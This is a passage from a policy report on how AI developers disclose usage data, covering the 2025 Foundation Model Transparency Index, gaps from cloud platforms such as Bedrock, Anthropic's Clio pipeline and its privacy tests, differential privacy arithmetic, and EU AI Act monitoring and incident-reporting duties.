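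Seven more indicators cover monitoring after release, but they mostly require policies rather than figures. To earn the point for misuse, a developer has to explain how to report an incident, how quickly it responds, and whether it publishes the results. Anthropic had published reports on malicious uses of Claude but did not earn the point, because the scorers found no policy on when it makes such reports public. None of the seven indicators requires developers to disclose how many requests their classifiers flagged.

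The index's scoring rules for information that developers lack or cannot disclose are important for cloud platforms. In earlier editions, some indicators required information that only another company had, such as the energy a cloud provider used to train the model. After discussions with developers, the researchers changed the scoring so that a developer now gets the point if it says that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the researchers "generally award the indicator", as long as the developer is clear about the obligation.

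### The 2025 results

The mean score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Developers earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data and 29% of those for impact. These were the lowest averages outside the questions on how companies build their models.

| Developer | Total (of 100) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Monitoring (of 7) | Report written by |
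|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 6 | 7 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 5 | 6 | 6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |
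| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Researchers |

The fall from 58 overstates how much disclosure declined. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They replaced 55 and revised 36, often with stricter rules. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four were below the mean.

Nine companies appear in both years. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while the other seven fell, including Mistral's by 37. The nine companies' average fell by only five or six points, compared with 17 for the overall mean. This comparison still mixes old indicators with new ones, and two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

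There is hardly any trend to measure in usage disclosure, because four of the five usage indicators were new in 2025. Only the one on geography had a predecessor.

The next table shows which developers scored on each of the five indicators. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI scored on none. AI21 Labs, Amazon and Midjourney have one point each, but the index's summary chart doesn't show which indicator each point was for.

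| Indicator | IBM | Writer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution channels with usage data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of usage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Classification of usage data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data retention and deletion policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geographic statistics | No | Yes | Yes | No |

On the split between consumer and enterprise use, IBM scored and Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

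### Points for not knowing

IBM received a "Yes" under "Amount of usage" without publishing the amount. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company wrote that it had no access to usage data from outside customers for any channel through which it distributes its Granite models. It gave the same answer for the channels with usage data, the amount of usage and the categories of use, and the scorers gave it all three points with the note "Disclosure about no usage data suffices".

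Writer, which builds models for businesses, probably earned its point for the amount in the same way. Wan and colleagues report that both companies said they lacked information from the firms that deploy their models, and that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

IBM has ten points across the usage and impact groups. Six of them reward a statement that it doesn't have the information or may not share it. The other four are for its deletion policy, a list of seven IBM products that use Granite, an explanation that its own channels serve only enterprises, and two customer examples with measured benefits. (One customer, Blue Pearl, cut the time it spent on data processing and analysis by 65%.)

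Anthropic has only five points in the same two groups, but it published more about what people do with its model. It scored for a dataset of usage categories and for statistics by country, both from its Economic Index, a series of studies of Claude's use. The public therefore knows more about the use of Claude than of Granite, even though IBM has more points.

The scoring rule is still reasonable, because a developer shouldn't lose points for information it cannot get, and it is useful to learn who has it. But the usage scores then measure how candid a company is about what it knows rather than how much the public can find out about usage.

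The point Anthropic received for distribution channels shows a different weakness. The question was which channels give Anthropic usage data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Claude.ai, Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as the only channels, but doesn't specify which of them provide usage data. The scorers accepted this list, although a precise answer would have cleared up much of the uncertainty about what AWS and Google share with Anthropic.

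### The reasons companies gave

IBM wrote that its terms "do not permit us to have access" to outside customers' usage data on watsonx.ai, even though it owns and operates that service. It has promised its own customers that it won't look at their data, or at least that the people who develop Granite won't. IBM could offer different terms, though its customers might object.

Some of IBM's other answers seem to conflict with this. It ranked watsonx.ai and Replicate, an outside service, as its top channels "by tokens consumed", and it said that most use of Granite on watsonx.ai was in the United States. IBM evidently had some kind of usage totals. It may have meant that it had no access to individual customers' records. If so, it could perhaps have published a monthly total.

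Customer confidentiality is a separate reason for not disclosing information. IBM said it could not share details of government contracts without the customer's consent, and the scorers gave it the point. It also called its contract terms "confidential and proprietary". The scorers were less lenient when IBM again answered that it had no usage data, this time about its largest enterprise customers. They replied that it could have ranked customers by revenue.

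Open-weight release is the strongest reason developers give for not disclosing usage. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run it. If the bank in the earlier example ran Granite on its own machines, IBM would have no record of the bank's requests unless the bank sent one. IBM reported millions of downloads but had no breakdown by country from the sites that distribute the files. It also said that much of its business runs on customers' premises, where it cannot see detailed usage.

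Five of the 13 flagship models had open weights. Their developers, except for IBM, scored poorly on usage. AI21 Labs got one point, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got none. Meta wrote its own report, and it would probably have earned at least one point by clearly stating that it could not see how others ran Llama.

Anthropic mostly did not give a reason for withholding usage information. Its full answer on monthly users, the split between consumers and enterprises, and its largest enterprise customers was "We cannot disclose this information." "Cannot" might refer to a contract, securities law or a company decision. Anthropic also said it was "not able to share" the usage of outside products built with Claude and questioned what this had to do with AI safety. Wan and colleagues found that, for 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it withheld it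 to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property.

Google gave more specific explanations, citing trade secrets for computing power and architecture, and the complexity of measurement for some questions about distribution channels and downstream impact. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators.

In the reasons that Wan and colleagues quote or summarise, no developer says that a contract with an outside cloud company stopped it from publishing usage figures. IBM and Writer come closest, saying that they lack information from deployers.

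### Do platform contracts explain the silence?

The argument that contracts limit disclosure is strongest for the content of requests. Anthropic cannot categorise prompts that stay with a platform such as Bedrock, so it could not publish a complete breakdown of what people use Claude for even if it wanted to. A developer in this position also has little reason to publicise that it cannot see a large part of its market.

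But a developer can expect the point if it explains that a platform's contract is the obstacle. Low scores are therefore more informative for the seven companies that wrote their own reports than for the others. Of these seven, Google and Meta have no usage points, and AI21 Labs, Amazon and OpenAI have one each. If contracts had been the obstacle, a couple of sentences explaining this should have earned several more points. Perhaps the contracts were confidential and the companies were reluctant to describe them, but that seems a limited defence, since a customer can read much of the arrangement in the published terms.

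A second difficulty is that all 13 companies had a channel of their own. Wan and colleagues classed each as offering a mobile app for consumers, an API (a way for other software to reach the model) or both. Seven had both, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Bedrock's terms do not stop OpenAI from publishing how many messages people send to ChatGPT. Midjourney and Meta, the two companies that the researchers classed as consumer-focused, together scored one point for usage.

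Google is a particularly clear case because it both develops Gemini and runs the cloud platform that sells it. It scored no points for usage, yet with its results for the second quarter of 2025, Google (2025) announced that more than 85,000 enterprises were building with Gemini and that usage had grown 35-fold in a year. Two of its senior staff also said publicly that its AI systems had processed over 980 trillion tokens in June, according to The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total*.

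These figures would not have satisfied the indicator, which requires the number of monthly queries for each channel of the flagship model. The token total covers Google's AI systems as a whole, and it may have risen partly because newer models use more tokens per answer. But Google was able to total its tokens for a month and chose to announce the result, so confidentiality does not prevent it from publishing a usage volume.

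Amazon likewise both develops its Nova models and runs the platform that offers them. It has to count tokens to bill customers, so it could have reported how much customers used the models. Its Customer Agreement restricts the reading of prompts, which might explain the lack of a breakdown by task, but not why Amazon has none of the seven impact points.

Selling to businesses does not seem to prevent disclosure either. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to enterprises, although one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about a model before they build on it, so its developer gains from providing them. The four enterprise-focused companies earned 11 of their 20 possible usage points, while the other nine earned 5 of 45. Some of those 11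 points were for having no data, so the gap in actual disclosure is smaller.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of scores that companies' choices, rather than structural constraints, drive transparency after release. This is persuasive for the index as a whole, but the spread is weaker evidence about usage, because IBM and Writer scored highest there partly by describing such a constraint. Companies' silence about usage of their own services supports the conclusion better.

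### Anthropic's missing points

Anthropic sells through several clouds, so it is a good test of how much contracts could explain gaps in disclosure. It missed seven of the 12 points for usage and impact.

| Missing point | Could a contract explain it? |
|---|---|
| Amount of usage | Partly, for Bedrock and Vertex AI; not for Claude.ai or Anthropic's own API |
| Deletion policy | No; the scorers found it unclear how quickly deletions reach the model |
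| Outside products using Claude | Partly; customers may want their usage kept private |
| Monthly users of Anthropic's own products | No cloud contract is involved |
| Consumer and enterprise shares | Hardly; revenue is an accepted measure |
| Largest enterprise customers | Perhaps, where a customer has a right not to be named |
| Largest government contracts | Perhaps, but the rule lets a developer omit contracts whose existence is secret |

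So contracts of some kind might account for four of the seven, and for three of those the relevant promise is more likely to be to the customer than to the cloud company. The exception is the amount of usage. Anthropic probably had this information, since under its 2024 terms it received usage volumes from both Bedrock and Vertex AI, but it may not have been free to publish it.

A year later, Anthropic's filing to go public gave the proportion of revenue that came through cloud marketplaces, so it was evidently possible to publish shares of revenue. This split differs from the one between consumers and enterprises, but it relies on the same kind of sales records.

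To disclose the amount of usage, Anthropic could have reported monthly queries for Claude.ai and its own API to one significant figure. If its agreements with AWS and Google prevented it from reporting the rest, it could have said so. That answer would probably have earned the point under the researchers' rule, and readers would have learned for the first time how large the unseen part was, or at least who could tell them.

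## Published studies of AI use: what can be counted and what is missing

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenRouter (a company that passes requests on to many models) have published statistics on what people do with AI. Most of the figures cover consumer use or services the publishing company runs itself. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock is almost certainly missing from all of them.

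### What the four studies count

In June, Anthropic (2026) published the latest edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each used seven days of traffic. The March edition drew on a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which lets it follow usage by the hour.

The June figures show how much a company can publish without quoting anyone. Conversations in chat and in Cowork, a Claude product for longer tasks, most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of these conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

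OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations to see how consumers' use of the product had changed since its launch. Gizmodo reported that work accounted for about 47% of use in June 2024 and 27% in June 2025, and that 4.2% of messages concerned programming.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), a Microsoft study, examined 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. The researchers' system extracted only a summary of each conversation. GeekWire noted that programming was less common in September 2025 than in January, which the researchers took as a sign that Copilot had spread beyond early technical users.

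*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is based on more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenRouter serves over five million developers and offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers, according to a shorter article about the same study, also titled *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025).

| Study | Sample | Period | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Index, June 2026 | Daily samples; the main text gives no total | Spring 2026, including April and May | API traffic that does not go directly through Anthropic |
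| OpenAI's ChatGPT study | 1.5 million conversations | From ChatGPT's launch to mid-2025 | Everything except consumer use |
| Microsoft's Copilot report | 37.5 million conversations | 2025, comparing January with September | Commercial and educational conversations |
| OpenRouter's study | More than 100 trillion tokens | Published in December 2025 | Requests that did not pass through OpenRouter |

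### Is cloud traffic in any of them?

The Economic Index includes some business use because it covers Anthropic's own API as well as Claude.ai. Anthropic defines the API data as "API traffic routed directly through Anthropic". That excludes Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, which Anthropic does not run.

It is less clear whether the June report includes requests made through Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic processes these requests, so it could in principle count them. But customers send them to an address that Microsoft supplies, so the phrase "routed directly" probably excludes them. The same doubt applies to the versions of Claude that Anthropic runs for customers of AWS and Google. The report's main text doesn't name any of these platforms, so readers have to infer whether they are included from a definition in brackets.

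OpenAI's study covers only consumers, so it excludes the companies that buy GPT through Foundry or Bedrock. Microsoft's report covers its Copilot assistant, not Foundry, and Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Releases Its First-Ever Copilot Usage Study* confirms that the report contains no commercial Copilot conversations.

OpenRouter is an exception because it is an intermediary between customers and developers, much as AWS and Google are, and it published figures covering many developers at once. Its customers may be quite unlike a large bank, though, so the study is better evidence of what an intermediary can publish than of what happens on Bedrock.

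### Two studies of scientists, one day apart

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a study of how scientists use their models. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) appeared on 5 November and examined 207,000 research sessions from consumer plans. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

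The next day, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reported on over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic counted sessions and OpenAI counted messages, so a long data analysis is one session in the first study but might be 40 messages in the second. OpenAI also averaged over scientists, which stops a few heavy users from dominating the result. Each company used its own categories, and their users may differ. The two sets of figures therefore can't be added together, and a percentage from AWS would be just as hard to combine with Anthropic's unless both companies used the same unit and categories.

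### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic produces many of its figures with a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. One example in the paper is a request for a social media caption about video marketing for small businesses, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

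1. **Extracting attributes.** Ordinary code records simple facts, such as the number of turns in the conversation. A language model answers other questions, such as what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out private information. Here it wrote that the user wanted a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.
2. **Clustering.** Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of groups, often thousands. The caption request joins other caption requests.
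3. **Dropping small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. The title for this group was "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
5. **Checking.** A model scores each description for privacy from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes descriptions that score below 3.
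6. **Building a hierarchy.** Clio places the groups inside broader ones. The caption group ends up under digital marketing.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts but not the conversations. If they already know which categories they want, they can skip the clustering, have the model choose from the same fixed list for every conversation, and count how many conversations fall into each category.

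Cost is unlikely to stop a cloud company from doing the same. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the model prices of the time, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### How accurate are the results?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, in 15 languages. Clio sorted the conversations into 20 broad categories and was right 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude was evasive about them.

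The researchers also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The most common problem was that summaries of long conversations covering several subjects left some of the subjects out. The researchers also reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups, and about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

These figures are good enough for a statement such as "about a quarter of conversations concern programming", but they do not apply to every question Clio can be asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the company tested accuracy only for topics, not for judgements about a user's mood or the model's behaviour. If asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong with nearly all of them.

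Anthropic also advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how common something is, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Fixed categories are better for that, and they would also suit cloud platforms better, since AWS and Google could apply the same list.

### How private are they?

In the main privacy test, a model scored data from 5,000 Claude.ai conversations at each stage. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and none of the final group descriptions scored 3 or lower. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, the scoring model was 98% accurate.

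In 2026 Anthropic asked a laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify users from results Anthropic was about to publish. The testers identified no one in the two weeks they had. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, but it plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

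*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) is less reassuring. It reports that an outsider could extract private details from up to 65% of the invented medical chats run through a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile against the real system. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the Imperial test did not adequately rule out the attack, and that layers of filtering cannot replace a mathematical guarantee.

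The Imperial test also has little bearing on business customers. The results came from a pilot in which three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The conversations all came from consumer plans, and Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers.

The pilot did address a different complaint about usage studies. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, who objects that companies publish what they choose and that there is "no independent source to corroborate it". In the pilot, outside researchers chose the questions. Anthropic (2026) reports that the Stanford researchers found people delegating consequential tasks to Claude in over half of conversations, which they had not expected from earlier research. Anthropic could review the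 results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and it altered or removed fewer than 5% of the groups in each study. But the researchers still depended on Anthropic to run the analysis, and they could study only traffic that Anthropic holds.

### What missing traffic does to a percentage

Suppose a developer can see 60% of the requests to its model, and half of those concern programming. The other 40% go through a cloud platform that reports nothing. The overall share of programming is

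overall share = (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × platform's share)

Programming requests in the developer's own data make up 30% of all requests. The overall programming share is therefore 30% if none of the platform's requests concern programming, and 70% if they all do. The developer cannot narrow that range using its own data.

A bigger sample doesn't narrow the range either. With a random sample of a million visible conversations, the developer could estimate the share among visible conversations to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The range for the overall share would still be 40 points wide, because its width equals the hidden fraction of the traffic.

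Now the platform reports that 20% of its requests concern programming. The overall share is 0.3 + (0.4 × 0.2), or 38%. With that one percentage, the developer can correct its published figure of 50%, which was 12 points too high.

The platform's number can be fairly rough. If its classifier was wrong and the correct figure was 30%, the overall share would be 42% instead of 38%. The platform has only 40% of the traffic, so a ten-point error in its number changes the total by four points. Even a crude classifier run on a small sample would therefore be much better than no number from the platform.

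Published studies give good reasons not to assume that hidden traffic resembles visible traffic. In the June Economic Index, personal use was less common in Claude Code and on Anthropic's API than in chats. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests for image-generation prompts, which were not among the main uses of Claude.ai. If the channels researchers can see differ this much, a platform favoured by banks and hospitals probably differs too.

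The Economic Index could be missing a large part of Claude usage. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If revenue tracked usage and the index left out everything sold through those marketplaces, the possible values for any single task's share of total usage would span 48 percentage points. Anthropic could narrow that range on its own by including the marketplace services it runs itself, provided its customers' terms allow that.

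The calculation also needs the sizes of the two parts, measured in the same unit. Anthropic may well know how many tokens its Bedrock customers use, but a share of tokens can be very different from a share of conversations. In the June report, work conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. At those rates, in a set of 90 explanations and 10 apps, the apps would make up 10% of the conversations and over 60% of the tokens.

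### Minimum group sizes

Before a platform shares its 20% figure, it has to make sure the figure doesn't reveal information about any one customer. The simplest protection is Clio's third step, which publishes nothing about groups that are too small. A bank could use a combined figure to learn about the other bank in a group of two, but it would learn very little about any one bank in a group of 500.

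Clio measures its minimum group size in accounts, which makes sense for consumers, who mostly have one each. On a cloud platform, a single company may have dozens, so a large bank could meet a 50-account minimum by itself. The platform would have to count separate companies instead.

Readers can also work out hidden numbers from the ones next to them. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium. Clio suppresses the third category because it is too small, but the reader can infer that the one remaining user was highly frustrated. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy breach unless it can be traced to a person or an organisation. Businesses might be easier to identify, since a region may have only one large hospital. Platforms could avoid the problem by merging small categories or suppressing a second one.

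### Adding noise

Differential privacy gives the mathematical guarantee that Annamalai and colleagues want. The publisher adds a random number to each result, large enough that nobody can tell whether a particular customer was in the data. This is much easier to do with simple counts than with sentences. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply to Clio because Clio writes descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues name one system for studying chats, Urania, that does offer a formal guarantee.

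The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Including one customer's data can change the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so any result is at most about 10.5% more likely with the bank in the data than without it, which makes the result very weak evidence that the bank was included.

Say a platform wants to publish how many of its customers use AI to process loans. Adding or removing one customer changes the count by at most one, so a standard method adds random noise to the count from a distribution centred on zero, with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1.

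| True count | Published count if the noise is +10 | Published count if the noise is −10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 customers | 50,010 | 49,990 | 0.02% |
| 8 customers | 18 | −2 | 125% |

The noise makes no practical difference to the first count but makes the second unusable. It will raise or lower a count by more than 10 about 37% of the time. A reliable count of eight customers would reveal a good deal about each of them, so this isn't a fault in the method.

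Publishing more figures weakens the guarantee. If a bank could appear in 100 separate counts, each with an ε of 0.1, the combined ε could be as high as 10. The factor would then be about 22,000 instead of 1.105, leaving the bank with hardly any protection. A platform would have to decide in advance how many tables to publish, or add more noise to each.

### The customer that is too big to hide

Both methods work best when every customer contributes about the same amount, but cloud customers contribute unequal amounts. If 60 insurers together use 100 billion tokens a month and one of them uses 90 billion, the group meets a minimum of 50 companies, yet anyone who knows which insurer is the largest user can estimate its usage from the total.

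A breakdown by task would reveal more. If the platform reported that the group used 88% of its tokens to process claims, the other 59 insurers could account for at most 10 billion of those 88 billion tokens. The large insurer must then have used at least 78 billion of its 90 billion tokens, or about 87%, on claims. A competitor would learn what the large insurer was automating, and on what scale, from a statistic about all 60 companies.

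Enough noise to hide the insurer would make the total useless. One customer can now change the result by 90 billion, so with an ε of 0.1 the average noise would have to be 900 billion, nine times the true figure.

The platform has better options. It could put insurers into a wider group, such as all financial companies. If that group used 5,000 billion tokens, the insurer's 90 billion would be less than 2% of the total. The platform could also withhold any total in which one company has too large a share, as statistical agencies commonly do when a single factory dominates an industry. Or it could count customers instead of tokens and report, say, that 40 of the 60 insurers use AI for claims. That figure is safer because the large insurer counts only once, but a regulator could not tell from it that nearly all the activity took place at one company, which may be what the regulator most wanted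 to know.

Anthropic's privacy rules for outside research cover this kind of harm by treating "organizational disclosure" as a breach, with a company's unannounced product plans as the example. But the pilot excluded business customers, so the Imperial testers never had data in which one large company could dominate a group. AWS or Google would need to run that test on their own customers' data before publishing figures by industry.

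## European law: duties that need usage information and rules that restrict it

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of their use and report serious incidents. It does not give developers a right to obtain the necessary information from a cloud platform, and data protection law limits what a platform may share. Developers that sell these models through Amazon Bedrock have these duties even though they have agreed not to see how customers use the models there.

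The Act, adopted in 2024, calls a model's developer its "provider". The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules cover only models with "systemic risk", roughly those at the frontier of capability whose harms could spread widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the Commission's code of practice say they assumed that these rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

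### Which duties depend on facts about use

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models in general, and Article 55 adds duties for those with systemic risk.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Does it need facts about actual use? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Record how it trained, tested and evaluated the model | Hardly |
| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53) | Explain the model's capabilities and limits | No |
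| Evaluation (Article 55) | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No, though real uses help in choosing tests |
| Systemic risk (Article 55) | Assess and reduce risks from the model's development, sale or use | Yes |
| Serious incidents (Article 55) | Track, document and report them | Yes |
| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | No |

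The technical documentation includes the tasks the developer intends the model to perform and how the developer distributes it. Anthropic could write this without knowing how Bedrock customers use Claude. *Article 53*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, also sets out what developers must tell companies that build on their models. In the earlier example, Anthropic gives the bank this information, and the article does not require the bank to send anything back.

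The systemic-risk duty is different because *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, expressly includes risks from a model's "use" and makes no exception for use through another company's service.

The European Commission may also designate further models as posing systemic risk, based partly on how many users they have. Under an annex to the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer that sold only through cloud companies might need their customer counts to know whether its model had reached that figure, but not any prompts.

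### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act describes these duties in a few lines. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set them out in detail in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while others must show compliance in another adequate way. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

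Signatories must carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects after release. If a developer offers its own product built on the model, the monitoring must include that product, so Anthropic has to monitor Claude.ai. The Code is much looser about use through other companies, listing 11 example methods that developers must "take into account" but need not use. One is privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs, and Anthropic's Clio system seems suited to this. Several others need no access to traffic, such as collecting user feedback or watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use.

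Developers must also send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time they release a model. It must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used" and explain the developer's uncertainties and assumptions about use. Developers must update the report if a material change in use undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must usually update it every six months even without such a change. If many Bedrock customers went from having Claude summarise loan applications to having it approve them, Anthropic might have to revise its report but have no way to notice the change.

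The Code lists the number of business users and end-users, including people who use the model inside another company's product, as a possible source of systemic risk. AWS could count the businesses from its usage records, but only the bank would know how many of its clients were affected by its use of Claude.

The Code recognises that cooperation with these downstream companies "may involve entering into agreements to share information" relevant to systemic risk, with proportionate protection for anything sensitive. This wording is in the introductory recitals, and "may" leaves the choice to the companies. The binding part requires developers to tell downstream companies and users about any incident-reporting channels that exist, but it cannot require the bank to use them.

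### When the clock starts for an incident report

A developer's first report to the AI Office is due within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

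The developer must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm is enough to require reporting. The deadlines don't start, however, unless the developer learns of the incident.

The design of monitoring systems could therefore affect what developers have to report. If OpenAI received a severe cyber alert about a customer through Private Safety Processing and then read in the news that hackers had used that customer's systems to attack a power company, it could hardly deny that it suspected a connection. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards send alerts to the customer, so in the same situation Anthropic might know only what was in the news.

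A full report also needs a root-cause analysis, including the relevant inputs and outputs, and any related patterns the developer has found, such as "aggregate data on near misses". Samwald and colleagues warn that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer hears of an incident. On a service with zero data retention, the operator deliberately discards the content.

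Developers have some discretion about what counts as a reportable serious incident. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a commentary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code of Practice leaves unanswered.

### Is a developer excused if it cannot see cloud traffic?

Neither Article 55 nor the Code's commitments exempt traffic that a developer cannot see. They don't expressly require it to negotiate for access either.

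The underlying duty to assess risks from use still applies when a developer lacks usage information. The best argument for an excuse is that the Code accepts gaps in what developers document. They provide incident details "to the best of their knowledge" and record what is missing, and they describe how other companies have built the model into their systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it. But these phrases limit only what a document has to contain.

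The cybersecurity duty, by contrast, covers the model's physical infrastructure. On Bedrock that infrastructure belongs to AWS, so Anthropic can fulfil the duty there only by relying on AWS and presumably on its contract with AWS. Developers are therefore already expected under the Act to settle some safety matters with the companies that host their models.

The most plausible reading is that a developer must obtain enough information for its monitoring to be "appropriate", which the Code defines as "suitable and necessary". For many models, the developer's own traffic and public sources might be enough. Anthropic would find this harder to argue for Claude Fable, because it told customers that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Detecting that misuse would seem to require at least safety signals or totals from AWS, though not the prompts themselves. AWS already reviews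 Fable traffic, so it might be enough for AWS to share its findings. Until the AI Office or a court rules, a developer could reasonably defend a less demanding reading.

### Does the platform have duties of its own?

A cloud company that only hosts another company's model doesn't seem to have the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* defines a provider as an entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. AWS did not develop Claude and sells it under Anthropic's name. AWS is the provider of its own Nova models, but its duties for Nova do not extend to Claude. The Act's distributor category covers companies that make AI systems available, but the Act does not count a model on its own as a system, so a platform that only hosts another company's model appears to be neither its provider nor its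 distributor.

A cloud platform's status under the AI Act could change with the product. If Microsoft sells an assistant built on Claude as its own product, Microsoft is the provider of that AI system. Platforms that add search, memory or ready-made agents to a hosted model are harder to classify. The European Commission has published guidelines on who counts as a provider, but according to its *General FAQ*, they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

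The Commission's main power to demand information has the same limit. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it send requests to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", which for Claude is Anthropic, wherever the model runs. The Commission can therefore use this article to question AWS about Amazon's own Nova models, but apparently not about Claude. It could ask Anthropic for its unpublished contract with AWS if it needed the contract to judge whether Anthropic was complying with the Act. Anthropic would have to answer, but it could not supply records that only AWS holds.

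The Commission can also test models itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, under which it may request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. The request also goes to the developer, which must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation. Anthropic has no login for the accounts in which Bedrock runs Claude, so it would need AWS's help to open them to inspectors. It could probably avoid this problem by offering the same model on its own machines, because the evaluation is meant to test the model, not to read customers' prompts.

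The regulation also provides for companies to share information with the Commission in real time through an API. A developer could in principle send usage totals continuously this way, but only for traffic it can count.

### What regulators must keep secret

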